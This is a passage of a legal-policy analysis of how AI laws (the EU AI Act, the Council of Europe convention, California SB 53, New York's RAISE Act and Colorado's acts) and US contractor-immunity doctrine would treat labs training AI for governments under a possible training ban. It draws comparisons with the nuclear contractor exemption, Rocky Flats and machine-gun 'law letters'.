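The lab could also sell the ministry a finished system instead of the model's weights. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market when its maker sells a system that contains it, but the lab's lawyers might argue that a system excluded from the Act cannot bring its model under the Act. The text still better supports the narrower exclusion, but a lab and a ministry that both wanted secrecy would have an arguable case.

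### Building for the military without an order

In 2022, while the Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked whether the exclusion would cover a company that built AI without an order from any public body but intended to sell it only to member states for military purposes. The center considered the answer unclear under the draft, which excluded systems "developed or used exclusively" for military purposes.

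The final wording drops the word "developed" and makes the exemption depend on the purpose for which a company places a system on the market. A system that a company offers only to armed forces appears to be exempt, whether or not anyone ordered it. Before the company makes the offer, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development for any customer, except testing in real-world conditions. The company can therefore go from the first experiment to the first sale without a government's approval.

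This makes the EU exclusion easier to claim than an exemption by contract. A contract shows that some official wanted the system. Under the EU wording, the company states its own purpose, and if military sales disappoint, it can turn to civil customers and start complying then. Similar wording in a ban might let a start-up train a general model for a declared military purpose and look for a buyer afterwards. Legislators could prevent this by requiring an order from a named agency before training starts, although that would favour established contractors, who already know the agencies.

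### EU case law on private companies

Critics argue that the EU should not have excluded private companies at all, because its own court had ruled that EU law can apply to companies carrying out national security orders. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), the Court of Justice considered a British law that let the government order network operators to hand bulk communications data to the intelligence agencies. The British government argued that national security was outside EU law. The court disagreed in October 2020, because the orders imposed duties on private companies whose handling of data EU law already regulated. If the agencies had collected the data themselves, without imposing duties on the operators, the EU's rules on communications data would not have applied. The court used the same reasoning in *La Quadrature du Net* the same day.

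Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. If that is right, a clause that also exempts contractors arguably conflicts with case law that ranks above the Act. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on policing and border AI, also lists the scope of the exemption as one of the points where the Act conflicts with existing law, and predicts substantial litigation. Constantino and van der Linden claim only that the EU treaties did not require the legislature to exclude national security from the Act.

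Member states reply that they never gave this power away. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each state, and Recital 24 relies on it. The recital also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI. Constantino and van der Linden are sceptical of this second point, since international tribunals act years after a war crime, if they act at all. They are more sympathetic to the idea that national rules can fill the gap. Dutch law, for instance, requires the country's intelligence service to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, but those duties do not obviously apply to a company that trains a model for the service.

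Constantino and van der Linden's modest claim is the stronger of the two criticisms. The 2020 rulings stop a government from citing national security to exempt companies from EU rules that already cover them. They do not require the EU to regulate every company it could, and here the legislature chose to leave some out. The court could still read "exclusively" narrowly, as it has long done with security exceptions. Data protection law may also still apply. Vogiatzoglou argues that it covers a national-security system that relies on personal data private companies originally collected.

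### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 requires each state that joins to apply the convention to its public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". A contractor that runs a welfare system for a ministry therefore has to meet the same standards as the ministry. States must also address the risks from other private companies, but have more choice in how they do so.

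The same article exempts most of a defense contractor's work. A state need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national-security interests, although it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defense at all. Constantino and van der Linden describe a December 2023 draft that would have exempted only "essential" national-security interests. The final text omits that word and also lacks the EU's "exclusively", so an activity that only partly serves national security might qualify. Verfassungsblog calls the national-security exception particularly hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security.

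Because the convention names contractors, a state cannot avoid it by outsourcing. But security work is exempt whether the state or a contractor does it.

### California's two clauses

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, excludes lawful federal activity and yields to federal contracts that conflict with it, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators added the federal activity exclusion while narrowing the bill to satisfy its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

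The exclusion for federal activity affects incident reporting less than it affects a developer's safety framework and risk summaries. The framework and summaries concern catastrophic risk, so they may leave out what federal agencies lawfully do with a model. But two of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A lab would have to report either one even if it happened during military work, unless its contract strictly conflicted with the duty to report.

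Delivering a model to the Pentagon generally counts as deployment under the act, which defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A lab that delivered a new frontier model to an agency would therefore have to publish a transparency report no later than the delivery, giving the release date and intended uses, even if the public could never use the model. The lab could redact details to protect national security. If the contract required the lab to keep the model's existence secret, even a redacted report would conflict with the contract, which would prevail over the act.

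The clause about contracts has few limits. It covers contracts with any federal body, including those with no role in defense. The contract can be newer than the duty it displaces, so a lab and an agency could agree next year on a confidentiality term that removes a duty the lab has today. The developer doesn't have to tell California that it is relying on the clause.

Whistleblowers could lose protection under this exemption. SB 53 forbids a developer to make a contract that prevents its safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. A federal contract that prohibited reports to the attorney general would break this rule, but it would also strictly conflict with the act, so the developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply. A court might well refuse to let a developer avoid the rule by signing such a contract, but the text doesn't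 rule it out.

A federal agency could also replace the state as the recipient of incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer that follows it counts as complying with California's rules, even if it doesn't require a report to California. This saves companies from reporting twice, but if the agency buying the model wrote the designated rule, that agency might be the only public body to receive the report.

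### New York's RAISE Act

New York has largely followed California. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state copied the term "catastrophic risk" from California. If New York copied the whole definition, it also copied the exclusion for lawful federal activity.

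Cooley's detailed comparison lists no clause in New York's RAISE Act that yields to federal contracts. If the act has none, a lab whose federal contract conflicted with it would have to rely on the constitutional limits on a state's power over federal contractors, which are less certain protection than an explicit exemption.

The original version, which Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That would have given labs a much stronger reason to want an exemption, but the amendment removed the prohibition before it took effect. The remaining restriction is that a large frontier developer must file a statement about its ownership and contacts and pay a fee before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It is unusual for a requirement to cover development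 as well as sale, but filing a statement is much easier than obtaining a licence.

New York also exempts certain types of organisation and one named body, whereas California has no exemptions by actor. New York's act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state that are engaged in academic research, and Empire AI, a research consortium with public and private members. An exemption for a named body can therefore benefit its private members. New York is stricter than California on incident reports. A developer that reports under a federal rule must send copies to the state regulator at the same time, so a public body other than the customer is also informed.

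### Colorado's repealed exemption

Colorado's 2024 act to prevent discrimination by AI had the broadest exemptions for contractors. Besides exempting contract work, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) exempted AI systems acquired "by or for" any federal agency, again with an exception for employment and housing decisions. A company could have used this clause without a contract from the Commerce Department, the Defense Department or NASA. For example, it would plausibly have covered a system that an integrator bought for the Energy Department.

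The contract clause was also loosely drafted. It said that nothing in the act applied to a developer "performing work" under such a contract, so read literally, a single Defense Department contract would have exempted the company's civilian business as well. A neighbouring clause on federally approved systems used the word "insofar" to limit the exemption to the relevant activity, but the contract clause had no such limit. A court would probably have read one in, because the act required anyone relying on an exemption to prove that the action qualified. Putting the burden of proof on the company was a good idea, and neither the EU's Article 2(3) nor SB 53's contract clause has an equivalent.

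Governor Jared Polis signed the act's replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original act was due to take effect on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI, which supplies the federal government, could delay it. In July, National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) still gave January as the start date.

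The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no exemption for federal contracts or for systems that federal agencies buy. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, lending, housing and health care. Many suppliers of general models will not be covered, because a company that supplies a component is a "developer" only if it intends or markets the component for such decisions. It is also not a developer if somebody else builds the component into a decision system without its knowledge. Most military work doesn't involve these decisions about people in Colorado, which may be why the legislature no longer saw a need to exempt it.

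### The laws by form of exemption

The table sorts the laws by form of exemption and considers what each clause would do in a ban on training general AI.

| Law | Form of exemption | Who benefits now | Effect in a ban on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | By purpose | Any body whose activity is exclusively military, defense or national security | Uncertain, because the exclusion names systems and not models |
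| Council of Europe convention | By purpose | States, and contractors acting for them | Each state could leave out its security work |
| SB 53, federal activity | By actor | Federal agencies, and perhaps their suppliers | An agency could train a model, but a supplier might not be able to |
| SB 53, conflicting contracts | By contract | Developers with a federal contract | A contract that ordered the training would override the ban |
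| RAISE Act | By actor | Universities and Empire AI, and federal agencies if New York copied California's full definition | The named research bodies could train a model |
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | By contract, with a separate exemption for federal purchases | Nobody, since the act never took effect | Contractors and probably subcontractors could train a model |
| Colorado's 2026 act | None for federal work | No federal supplier as such | Contractors would have to obey, within constitutional limits |

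The effect of SB 53's contract clause would change the most if legislators moved it into a ban. SB 53 is a transparency law, and a company can usually perform a federal contract and still publish a safety framework, so the clause removes few duties. In a ban, it would let any federal agency waive the whole prohibition for a company by signing a contract that ordered the banned training.

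## Court rulings on contractors that share a government's immunity

A federal contractor can sometimes be exempt from a state law even if the law itself contains no exemption. The US Constitution limits what states may do to the federal government, and courts have extended part of that protection to the companies the government hires. SB 53's clause on conflicting contracts may therefore give developers some protection that courts would have given them anyway. A contractor's protection is narrower than the government's own, and judges disagree about its limits.

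### Immunity from state law

The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars states from controlling the federal government's operations or singling them out for worse treatment. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2022), in *The GEO Group v. Newsom*, traces the doctrine to 1819, when the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland tax on the Bank of the United States. In 1920 the Court held that Maryland could not require a postal employee to get a state driving licence to drive on duty.

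Contractors have weaker protection from state law. A state can make federal work more expensive by taxing the company that does it, and during the Second World War the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania apply its milk-price rules to a dairy that supplied soldiers on a base. But a state may not decide who does federal work. In 1956 the Court held that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a builder on a federal project, because federal officials had already judged the builder fit and the state's licensing board would have had a "virtual power of review" over their judgment.

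### California's ban on private detention

In 2019 California passed AB 32, which said that "a person shall not operate a private detention facility within the state". In California, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains immigrants, relied almost entirely on private facilities. The GEO Group, a private prison company, ran two of them. GEO and the federal government sued, and a district court refused to suspend the law for ICE's contractors while the case went on.

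In September 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for GEO by eight votes to three. Congress had told the Secretary of Homeland Security to arrange "appropriate places of detention", and the department had chosen private ones. AB 32 would have overridden that choice. Judge Nguyen reasoned that if California could not make ICE's contractors get a licence, it could not ban them all. Under AB 32, ICE could still have leased the buildings and run them itself, but only after finding staff and getting the owners to agree.

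The majority assumed for the sake of argument that AB 32 was a neutral law that applied to contractors generally, and still found it likely to be unconstitutional. It also found the law likely to be preempted, under the rule that a state law gives way when it conflicts with federal law or obstructs what Congress wanted. The judges held that GEO and the government would probably win as to ICE's contractors, but they did not suspend AB 32 themselves and sent the case back for the district court to consider the remaining conditions for an injunction.

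Chief Judge Mary Murguia, dissenting, accepted that AB 32 substantially interfered with important federal operations. But she read a Supreme Court ruling from earlier that year, *United States v. Washington*, as giving immunity only from state laws that regulate the government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. AB 32 regulated only companies, so any wider protection would have to come from preemption, and she found no clear sign that Congress meant to displace state laws on the health and safety of detainees. The majority replied that the 2022 ruling concerned discrimination and had not settled what happens when a neutral law gives a state control of federal work. I think the majority has the stronger argument on this point, but only as long as the Supreme Court leaves the 1956 ruling alone.

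The Third Circuit has since sided with the Ninth in a case over a New Jersey law that barred companies from contracting to run immigration detention centers. The Third Circuit treated the law as a direct regulation of the federal government despite its "clever" construction. The vote was 2–1, according to WHYY's *N.J. law banning immigration detention contracts overturned by U.S. appeals court*.

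### Boeing and the nuclear site

An older Ninth Circuit case concerns how a contractor does federal work. For decades the federal government tested rockets and ran nuclear reactors at the Santa Susana Field Laboratory near Los Angeles, where one reactor partly melted down in 1959. The Energy Department later hired Boeing, which owned most of the land, to clean up the radioactive contamination. A 2007 California law then required the site to be clean enough for a subsistence farmer to live off the land. Cleaning the groundwater to that standard could have taken 50,000 years.

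In *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014), usually cited as *Boeing v. Movassaghi*, Judge Andrew Kleinfeld held a California cleanup law invalid on two grounds. The law regulated the Energy Department directly, even though Boeing did the work, because it replaced the department's cleanup standards with California's. It also discriminated, because California imposed its standard only on the site Boeing was cleaning up.

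Kleinfeld relied partly on a 1988 Supreme Court case about a nuclear plant that the government owned and a company ran. Such a facility is immune from direct state regulation unless Congress clearly allows such regulation. A company that trained a model at Los Alamos or Lawrence Livermore, which are run the same way, could therefore claim stronger protection than one using its own data center.

### State laws that contractors must obey

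After the ruling on AB 32, Washington State agreed not to enforce a similar ban against GEO's detention center in Tacoma. In 2023 it passed a law on conditions inside private detention centers instead. The law requires clean living areas, nutritious food and safe air, and it lets state officials make unannounced inspections. GEO won an injunction, but the Ninth Circuit vacated it in August 2025.

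Judge William Fletcher (2025), in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Inslee*, called this law "poles apart" from AB 32. It did not close the center or limit whom ICE could hold there. GEO had to bear any extra cost, and its contract already told it to obey state law and to follow the strictest standard where standards conflicted. (One passage that Fletcher quotes from the AB 32 ruling, on the states' power over health and safety, actually comes from Murguia's dissent. The majority had made a similar point more cautiously.)

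The court had more difficulty deciding whether the Washington law discriminated, because in practice the law covered only GEO's center. GEO wanted the court to compare the center with state prisons, which had lighter duties. Fletcher instead compared it with private facilities that hold people who have committed no crime, such as psychiatric hospitals, and found that the duties were almost identical as written. He left the detailed comparison to the district court.

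GEO has also lost so far in a case over detainee pay. It paid detainees in Tacoma $1 a day, and a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld a $23.2 million award against it under Washington's minimum-wage law, as Bloomberg Government's *High Court Review of Detainee Wage Case Threatens Legal Strategy* reports. The panel rejected GEO's immunity claim because nothing in the ICE contract stopped the company from paying the minimum wage. GEO has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court's docket for *No. 25-828* shows that it requested the federal government's views in May 2026 and received them in September.

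Colorado was less successful than Washington. A 2026 law required inspections of immigration detention centers at least every three months, at the center's expense, with penalties of up to $50,000 for each refusal. It applied only to GEO's center in Aurora. On 20 August, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico (2026), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, blocked only the new inspection rules. Colorado's older health laws still applied, as GEO accepted, and the county could still inspect the center. Domenico saw no need to block new rules on staffing and reporting because they were not yet in force. He limited the injunction to the rest of GEO's contract, due to expire on 15 October 2026, because a new contract might change the analysis.

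The Washington and Colorado rulings are hard to reconcile. Fletcher asked whether other facilities had similar duties under any state law. Domenico thought similar duties were not enough, since no other facility had to obey the particular law at issue. Fletcher also relied on GEO's promise to obey state law, while Domenico read a similar promise as plausibly covering only general laws that existed when GEO signed.

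Despite these differences, the cases support a workable rule. A contractor must normally obey a safety law that applies to everyone in the same business, if it can do so while still performing its federal contract. A state may not single out federal contractors for heavier duties. At least in the Ninth Circuit, courts can block even a neutral law if it prevents federal officials from using the contractor they chose or changes the work they ordered.

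### The Yearsley and Boyle defenses

Two other doctrines protect contractors from liability, usually in suits for damages. The first comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a company to build dikes on the Missouri River, and the work washed away nearly 100 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable. A contractor has this defense if the government had lawful authority to order the work and the contractor stayed within the government's orders.

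In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, in February 2026, the Supreme Court considered what kind of protection *Yearsley* gives contractors. Detainees at the Aurora center had sued GEO because it made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other jobs. The district court found that ICE's contract had not instructed GEO to adopt these policies, so *Yearsley* did not protect it. GEO wanted to appeal at once, arguing that it shared the government's immunity from being sued.

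All nine justices ruled against GEO. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that *Yearsley* lets a contractor defend itself by showing that it acted lawfully, but does not give it the government's immunity. A contractor that loses on this defense before trial must therefore wait until after the trial to appeal. The two sides settled before trial, according to Law360's *GEO Strikes Settlement Before Trial In Colo. Forced Labor Suit*.

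The second defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), which concerned a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. The pilot's father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

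1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The defense does not usually cover a stock product that the government simply bought. It also does not cover a feature that the specifications did not mention. The Court gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the maker can provide it and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

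The U.S. Supreme Court returned to *Boyle* in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A soldier had sued the military contractor Fluor over a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a Fluor subcontractor, and the Army had found that Fluor failed to supervise him as its contract required. The Court let the suit proceed by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the lax supervision. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that the Constitution gives the war powers to the federal government alone and that a state should not regulate security on a base in a war zone.

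Justice Clarence Thomas also wrote more broadly in the majority opinion that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states can regulate federal contractors "on the same terms as any private company", even if this indirectly burdens federal work. That supports Murguia's side in the dispute over AB 32. But *Hencely* does not mention the 1956 licensing case, and it concerns a negligence suit after a bombing, which does not prevent the military from hiring any contractor.

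### Whether a contractor is a "person"

Courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), holding that a federal agency was not a "person" who could ask the patent office to review a patent under a 2011 law. But the presumption does not always apply. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a law forbidding any "person" to intercept and disclose telephone calls covered federal agents.

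The presumption does not ordinarily extend to contractors. Federal law defines "person" to include companies unless the context shows otherwise, and the Supreme Court held in 1982 that contractors do not become part of the government by working for it. AB 32 used the word "person" and plainly covered GEO. The dispute was about whether California could constitutionally apply the ban to the company. In the wage case, the State of Washington (2026) makes the same distinction. Its minimum-wage law has never covered the federal government but has always covered private companies.

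### A state ban and a model for the Pentagon

No court has decided whether California could enforce a blanket ban on training general AI against a lab in the state that had signed a contract to train a general model for the Pentagon. Any answer is an inference from cases about prisons, dikes and helicopters.

The lab could not easily claim discrimination, because the ban would apply to everybody. But if California exempted its own universities, as New York's RAISE Act does for academic research, the lab could argue that the state treated its own researchers better than the Pentagon's. A court would then have to decide whether the two kinds of work were comparable.

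The lab's better argument would be that California was controlling federal work. The Pentagon would have chosen the lab to train the model, and the ban would forbid the lab to do so. California could reply that AB 32 applied only to companies working for governments, whereas its AI ban covered a whole industry. It could also argue that the Pentagon could train the model itself or hire a lab in another state. The Ninth Circuit gave little weight to similar alternatives for ICE, so the lab would probably win there. The Supreme Court is harder to predict. The majority in *Hencely* favoured state power over contractors, but the three dissenters would probably support the Pentagon, and a ban would obstruct military work far more than a damages suit would.

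A win for the lab would cover only the work the Pentagon ordered. If the lab had trained the model for its own business and then offered it to the Pentagon, no federal decision would have required the training, and the ban should apply. The state could still forbid sales to banks. It might also be able to forbid the lab from keeping a copy after the contract ended, though the lab would probably ask the Pentagon to require it to keep one. In practice, the ruling would work much like an exemption by contract, with judges settling its limits case by case.

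If somebody sued the lab over the training itself, the lab could use *Yearsley* as a defense, but it would have to show that the Pentagon lawfully ordered the training and that the lab did no more than the contract required. A lab that trained a larger model than the Pentagon wanted, so that it could use the extra capability elsewhere, would have exceeded its orders. After *Menocal*, a lab that lost this argument early would have to go through a trial before it could appeal, which would be awkward for a secret project.

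*Boyle* would matter only if the finished model hurt someone, and it is a poor fit for general AI. A contract for a model that can translate intercepted calls and write software specifies results, much like the contract for the air conditioner. Developers do not design a model's behaviour piece by piece as engineers design a hatch, so the Pentagon could rarely approve a precise specification for the behaviour that caused the harm. A lab that sold the Pentagon its ordinary commercial model would have an even weaker claim, because that model is close to a stock product.

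### If Congress passed the ban

Intergovernmental immunity restrains states, so it would not help the lab against a federal ban such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That act would treat the lab as a "person" even if the Pentagon was not one. *Yearsley* would probably fail too, because an agency cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what Congress has forbidden it to do. The Supreme Court applied a similar principle in 1804 to Captain George Little of the US Navy, who had seized a Danish ship on orders that went beyond what Congress allowed. He had to pay damages to the ship's owner although he had acted in good faith.

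Congress could also decide in advance how far state AI bans reach. Federal law already lets states apply the same hazardous-waste rules to federal facilities as to anyone else, though not to radioactive material covered by the Atomic Energy Act. A similar clause for AI would let a state enforce its ban against the Pentagon's suppliers. Congress has sometimes done the opposite and protected contractors by statute, including those that carried out nuclear weapons tests.

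## Nuclear materials and machine guns: two earlier exemptions for state suppliers

Long before anyone proposed banning general AI, American law let private companies make things for the government that they could not freely make for anyone else. Since the 1940s, companies have made plutonium and parts for nuclear weapons under government contract without a licence from a civil regulator. Since 1986, gun makers have been able to sell new machine guns to governments but not to the public.

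### The nuclear contractor exemption

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 generally requires a licence to run a reactor or to handle "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Section 110 exempts companies that process this material, or build or operate facilities, "under contract with and for the account of" the Atomic Energy Commission. At the time, the commission ran the weapons programme and also licensed civil reactors. Congress split it up in 1974, and the weapons work eventually went to the Energy Department, while licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 110 also exempts reactors that the Defense Department acquires with the president's authorization, and the contractors who use them.

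This is an exemption by contract, but it is narrower than Colorado's, which uses the phrase "in connection with". It does not cover work that a contractor does for itself at the same plant, because that work is not "for the account of" the government.

The NRC regulation *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, specifies which companies are exempt. The Energy Department's prime contractors need no licence for work at a site that the government owns or controls, or for work on nuclear weapons anywhere. Subcontractors, and prime contractors doing other work elsewhere, are exempt only if the NRC, which is not their customer, decides that the law allows it and that the contract gives adequate assurance of public safety.

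Congress also limited the Energy Department's exemption. Orrick's *Beyond the NRC* (2026), a law firm's guide for reactor developers, explains that the NRC kept control of any department reactor that supplies an electric utility or demonstrates that a design is suitable for commercial use. The Defense Department has more freedom and may let a reactor sell some electricity to civilians if the reactor's main purpose is military.

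### Rocky Flats

The agency that hired the exempt contractors still oversaw them. From 1946, the Energy Department and its predecessors relied on their own staff to keep nearly all their nuclear sites safe, according to GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors. The department wrote its safety requirements into contracts and typically agreed to pay the damages if a contractor caused a nuclear accident.

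Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made plutonium triggers for nuclear bombs. The aerospace company Rockwell International ran it for the Energy Department from 1975. According to *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003), the operators' profit depended on subjective performance ratings, and the government protected them from most financial risks.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had trouble getting Rockwell even to accept its authority. In December 1988 the company agreed to pay $47,500 over leaking transformers and badly stored toxic chemicals. The Associated Press' *Toxic Case Costs Rockwell $47,500* (1988) reported that the EPA called this the company's first admission that the agency had jurisdiction at the plant. Rockwell denied that the payment was a fine, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fines Own A-Plant $47,500 for Toxic Waste* reported that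 it was the largest civil sanction imposed on a federal facility up to then.

In June 1989 the FBI and the EPA raided the plant. They suspected Rockwell of secretly burning waste in an incinerator that regulators thought was closed, and of dumping polluted water at night. That September Rockwell sued the government, claiming that its contract required it to break federal hazardous-waste law (*Rockwell Sues U.S. Over Contract*, Los Angeles Times, 1989). The department replaced Rockwell with another contractor, EG&G.

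Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to five felonies and five misdemeanors for mishandling toxic waste, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. A House subcommittee calculated that this was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned from running the plant between 1987 and 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. The subcommittee also found that for much of Rockwell's time at the plant, the Energy Department had assigned the equivalent of two full-time workers to environmental oversight. Prosecutors did not think they could prove the most serious allegations. They said none of the violations Rockwell admitted had released pollution that put people outside the plant in imminent danger.

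Special Grand Jury 89-2, which heard the evidence, took a harsher view. Its report (1992) accused the department, as well as Rockwell and EG&G, of an "on-going criminal enterprise". If the jurors were right, replacing the contractor had not solved the problem, because the same customer, the department, was still in charge.

Prosecutors had also found evidence of worker-safety violations at Rocky Flats, but they could not use it because the department had not properly written its own safety rules. Congress had exempted the department from the ordinary workplace-safety regulations on the understanding that it would do so.

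Rockwell was convicted under environmental laws that applied to the plant despite section 110 and gave outside investigators a reason to enter it. If those laws had made an exception for conflicting federal contracts, as SB 53 does, Rockwell might have been able to use its complaint about its contract as a defense.

Neighbors of the plant waited much longer for compensation. After 26 years of litigation, Rockwell and Dow Chemical, the plant's previous operator, agreed to a $375 million settlement with about 15,000 property owners, according to Courthouse News' *$375 Million Settlement for Rocky Flats Nuke Plant*.

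### Fines for contractors

Congress gave the Energy Department the power to fine its contractors in August 1988, the summer before the raid. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, legislators worried about who would pay for a nuclear disaster. Congress increased the damages the government promised to cover and made that coverage compulsory. In exchange, contractors could be fined for breaking the department's nuclear safety rules. The U.S. Code now allows fines of up to $100,000 a day for each violation.

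The department did not start using this power until 1996. It had decided that it could fine contractors only under formally issued rules, and most of its requirements were internal orders. By 1999 it had issued enforceable rules for only two of 11 planned areas of safety. Its field offices also applied one of those rules inconsistently, requiring closed reactors at the Savannah River site in South Carolina to follow it but not similar ones at Hanford in Washington State.

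Between 1996 and 1999 the department took 33 enforcement actions and assessed $1.8 million in fines. About a third of that amount was assessed against nonprofit contractors that did not have to pay. Congress had exempted the operators of several research laboratories, including the University of California, which ran Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, partly because it feared they would quit rather than risk their own money. In 2005 Congress replaced the exemption with a cap, so that a nonprofit's fines cannot exceed the fees it is paid under the contract in one year.

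GAO still considered the programme worthwhile because it made safety problems more visible and was relatively independent. But the programme relied mostly on contractors to report their own violations.

### Private reactors under the old exemption

The Energy Department has recently extended its nuclear exemption to companies that want to sell reactors commercially. In June 2025 it started a Reactor Pilot Program for new designs, and that August it selected 11 projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Pathway to Test Advanced Reactors* (2025) promoted the program as a way to unlock private funding and a "fast track to commercial licensing". The reactors would not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would later fast-track the designs, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025). An NRC paper traces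 the department's authority to section 110.

The department's safety rules previously covered a few experimental reactors on government property. Several of the new reactors are outside its national laboratories (Michigan Public, 2026). The department also rewrote its rules and shared them with the companies but not with the public. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) disclosed this in January, and the department published the rules about a month later. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the new standards are vague and leave a great deal to the companies' discretion.

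The programme has been fast. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that four reactors had achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. A test reactor built by the company Oklo in Texas did so in August, less than a year after groundbreaking. The department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

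The legal basis is less secure. A reactor that a company pays for and hopes to sell copies of is not obviously "for the account of" the government. A company working towards a commercial licence would also find it hard to test its design without demonstrating that it is suitable for commercial use, which would bring the reactor under the NRC. The department could answer that these are research reactors and that the companies still need a licence before they can sell power commercially. A court might accept that, although there is little difference between this kind of research and a commercial demonstration.

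In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made it easier for these designs to return to civil use. Its rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, lets a company applying for a commercial licence cite an earlier authorization by the Energy or Defense Department as evidence that its design is safe. The company must explain how that authorization satisfies the NRC's requirements, and show that any changes to the design or location meet them too. The executive order behind the rule goes further, directing the NRC to review only new risks, not those the authorizing department has already addressed.

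Commercial reactors were already legal with a licence, so the companies have only gained a faster route to building them. Under a ban on general AI, the same arrangement would give a company much more, because it could train a forbidden model for the Pentagon. If Congress later relaxed the ban, the company could offer the Pentagon's approval as evidence that the model was safe to sell, while competitors that had obeyed the ban would have no model to submit.

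### The machine-gun ban and law letters

The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 made it a crime to possess or transfer a machine gun, with two exceptions. Civilians may keep and trade guns that somebody lawfully possessed before the ban took effect on 19 May 1986. Government agencies, including local police departments, may acquire new ones, so manufacturers still make them.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the ban, lets licensed dealers acquire new machine guns as sales samples if a police department has asked for a demonstration. The department makes the request in a "law letter". It can also use one to buy guns for itself, as Western Iowa Today explains. Dealers must transfer their samples to a government body or another qualified licensee before going out of business.

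Some police chiefs have signed false letters. Brad Wendt, the chief in Adair, Iowa, also owned a gun shop. Between July 2018 and August 2022, he wrote nearly 40 letters asking to buy or see demonstrations of 90 machine guns for a department of two officers, according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors said he made almost $80,000 by reselling guns he had bought for the department, ABC News reported in *Former Iowa police chief sentenced to 5 years in prison*. He also used the letters to get guns for his shop, including a .50-caliber machine gun that he mounted on his armored Humvee. A jury convicted him in February 2024 of conspiracy, false statements and illegal possession of a machine gun, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

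According to the ATF, Dorian LaCourse, the former police chief of Addyston, Ohio, signed letters for two Indiana dealers that falsely said the village police wanted to buy machine guns. The scheme involved about 200 weapons, according to Police Magazine (2022). LaCourse got three years' probation, including six months of home detention, and both dealers pleaded guilty.

Federal prosecutors in Maryland have also charged two other chiefs and several dealers. Maryland Matters' *Maryland's U.S. attorney charges out-of-state police chiefs, firearms dealers* reports that one of the chiefs was the only member of a North Dakota police department. He allegedly signed 32 letters asking for demonstrations of more than 70 firearms.

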